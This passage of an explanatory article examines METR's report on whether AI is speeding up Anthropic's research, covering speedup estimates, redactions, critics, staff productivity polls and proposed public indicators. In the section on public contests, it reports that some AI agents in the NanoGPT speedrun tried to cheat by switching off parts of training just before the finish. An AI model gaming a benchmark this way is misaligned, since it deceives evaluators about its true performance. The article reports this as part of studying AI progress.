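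The result also depends on the earlier rate used for comparison. When METR included models from all developers, it found a speedup of 1.4 times. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. If the earlier rate was 20 points a year instead of about 15, a current rate of 29 is only 1.45 times as fast.

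METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but it is much less certain of its guess that AI caused about 80 percent of it. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted that analysis.

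Outsiders would have struggled to reach these conclusions. Anthropic trained three unreleased models between July and October, and the newest of them make a lasting acceleration look more plausible than a single jump. If progress runs at 29 points a year and the company keeps a model unreleased for four months, the public falls almost 10 points behind, which is about eight months of progress at the old rate.

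### The response and the critics

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

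This is a reasonable argument for hiding the methods, but METR says that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may read news of fast progress differently from regulators. thezvi thinks the access deserves credit but supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

Other critics reinterpreted the public part. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and suspects one large jump with Claude Mythos, followed by a moderate acceleration. On this reading, a slope 1.63 times as steep as before Mythos fits the data quite well. METR's analysis counts against a jump alone, but it doesn't rule out a jump combined with a smaller acceleration.

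Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, had found no sustained doubling. According to thezvi, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. That figure, the 1.7 in the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 and METR's 1.9 all lie within METR's interval. Anthropic and METR therefore agree more about the pace than about whether it has doubled, a threshold near the middle of that interval. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy.

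People also disagreed about whether the news was surprising. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while thezvi hadn't expected anyone to be surprised. The report was about as close to an alarm as a report can be, and it greatly changed some well-informed people's views, but it didn't settle the argument.

### Why it feels faster than it is

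Without internal data, outsiders have to rely largely on what AI users say about themselves. In informal Slack polls in October, answered with emoji, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said of Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence.

The answers could be honest and still be compatible with a doubling of the overall pace of progress. Suppose AI speeds up 55 percent of the work 6-fold, and the rest, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The whole process then goes about 1.8 times as fast. If the speed-up of that same work rises to 12-fold, the whole process goes about twice as fast. So the staff could feel their productivity had doubled within months while the company's overall pace rose by only about a tenth.

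In 2026, METR researcher Kwa tried to infer the effect from the amount of code produced instead. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa finds that under several standard economic models, this implies coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. This assumes that each line is as useful and as concise as before, which is doubtful now that code takes so little effort to produce. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

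In a wider survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. They reported a larger gain in speed, about threefold. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the trial in which programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

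METR (2026) thinks its attempt to repeat that trial probably gave only a lower bound on how much AI helps, because programmers did not submit the tasks on which they expected it to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Trials like this become unreliable once people depend on AI, which is when the results matter most.

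### Signs that would be public, early and hard to dispute

No single indicator does well on all three counts.

| Sign | Who can see it | When it would appear | Main reason to dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output grows 10% in a year | Everyone | Probably late | Very little |
| Benchmark scores of released models | Everyone | Months after the company knows | Tests favour work that is easy to check |
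| AI agents win public research contests | Everyone | Possibly early | The problems are small |
| Staff say AI makes them much faster | The company | Early | People misjudge the time they save |
| Benchmark scores of unreleased models | The company and its evaluators | Early | The result depends on which models count |
| AI does month-long research projects as well as people | Whoever runs the test | Fairly early | Judging open-ended research is subjective |

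Public contests deserve more attention than they get. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and anyone can check the result. METR used it to estimate how much money can be spent on AI agents before people could make the same improvement for less. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the limit was in the low thousands of dollars, compared with about $250,000 of human effort in total. Agents had barely contributed to progress, and some had tried to cheat by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. But METR hadn't tested the newest models, and a rise in the limit to $100,000 would be hard to dismiss as a sign of AI progress.

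AI's success at month-long research projects comes closest to a sign that both sides would accept in advance. Soon after GPT-5's release, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The median expert said 20 percent and the median superforecaster 8 percent. Both groups then gave estimates assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent and the experts' to 20.5, so the gap almost disappeared. Assuming that AI had beaten people at day-long tasks would have changed the estimates little, since many of the forecasters already expected that by 2027.

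But agreeing about the speed of progress wouldn't make people agree about its danger. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling in a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 percent and the experts' was above 18 percent. The two groups still disagreed when they imagined progress three or even ten times faster. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that people might not prepare for the same future even if they had excellent evidence of faster progress.

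A simple improvement would be for every leading company to publish the date its staff get access to each model and the model's score on a fixed set of tests run by outsiders. This would reveal little about how the company built the model, and Anthropic has already let METR publish similar scores under code names.

Such figures could also settle part of the dispute about METR's study. Over the next year, Anthropic's best score should rise by about 29 points if the current trend continues, about 25 if dprkay's smaller acceleration is right, and about 15 if there was only a single jump. Six months of scores might be enough to test the single jump, but telling 25 from 29 would take longer.
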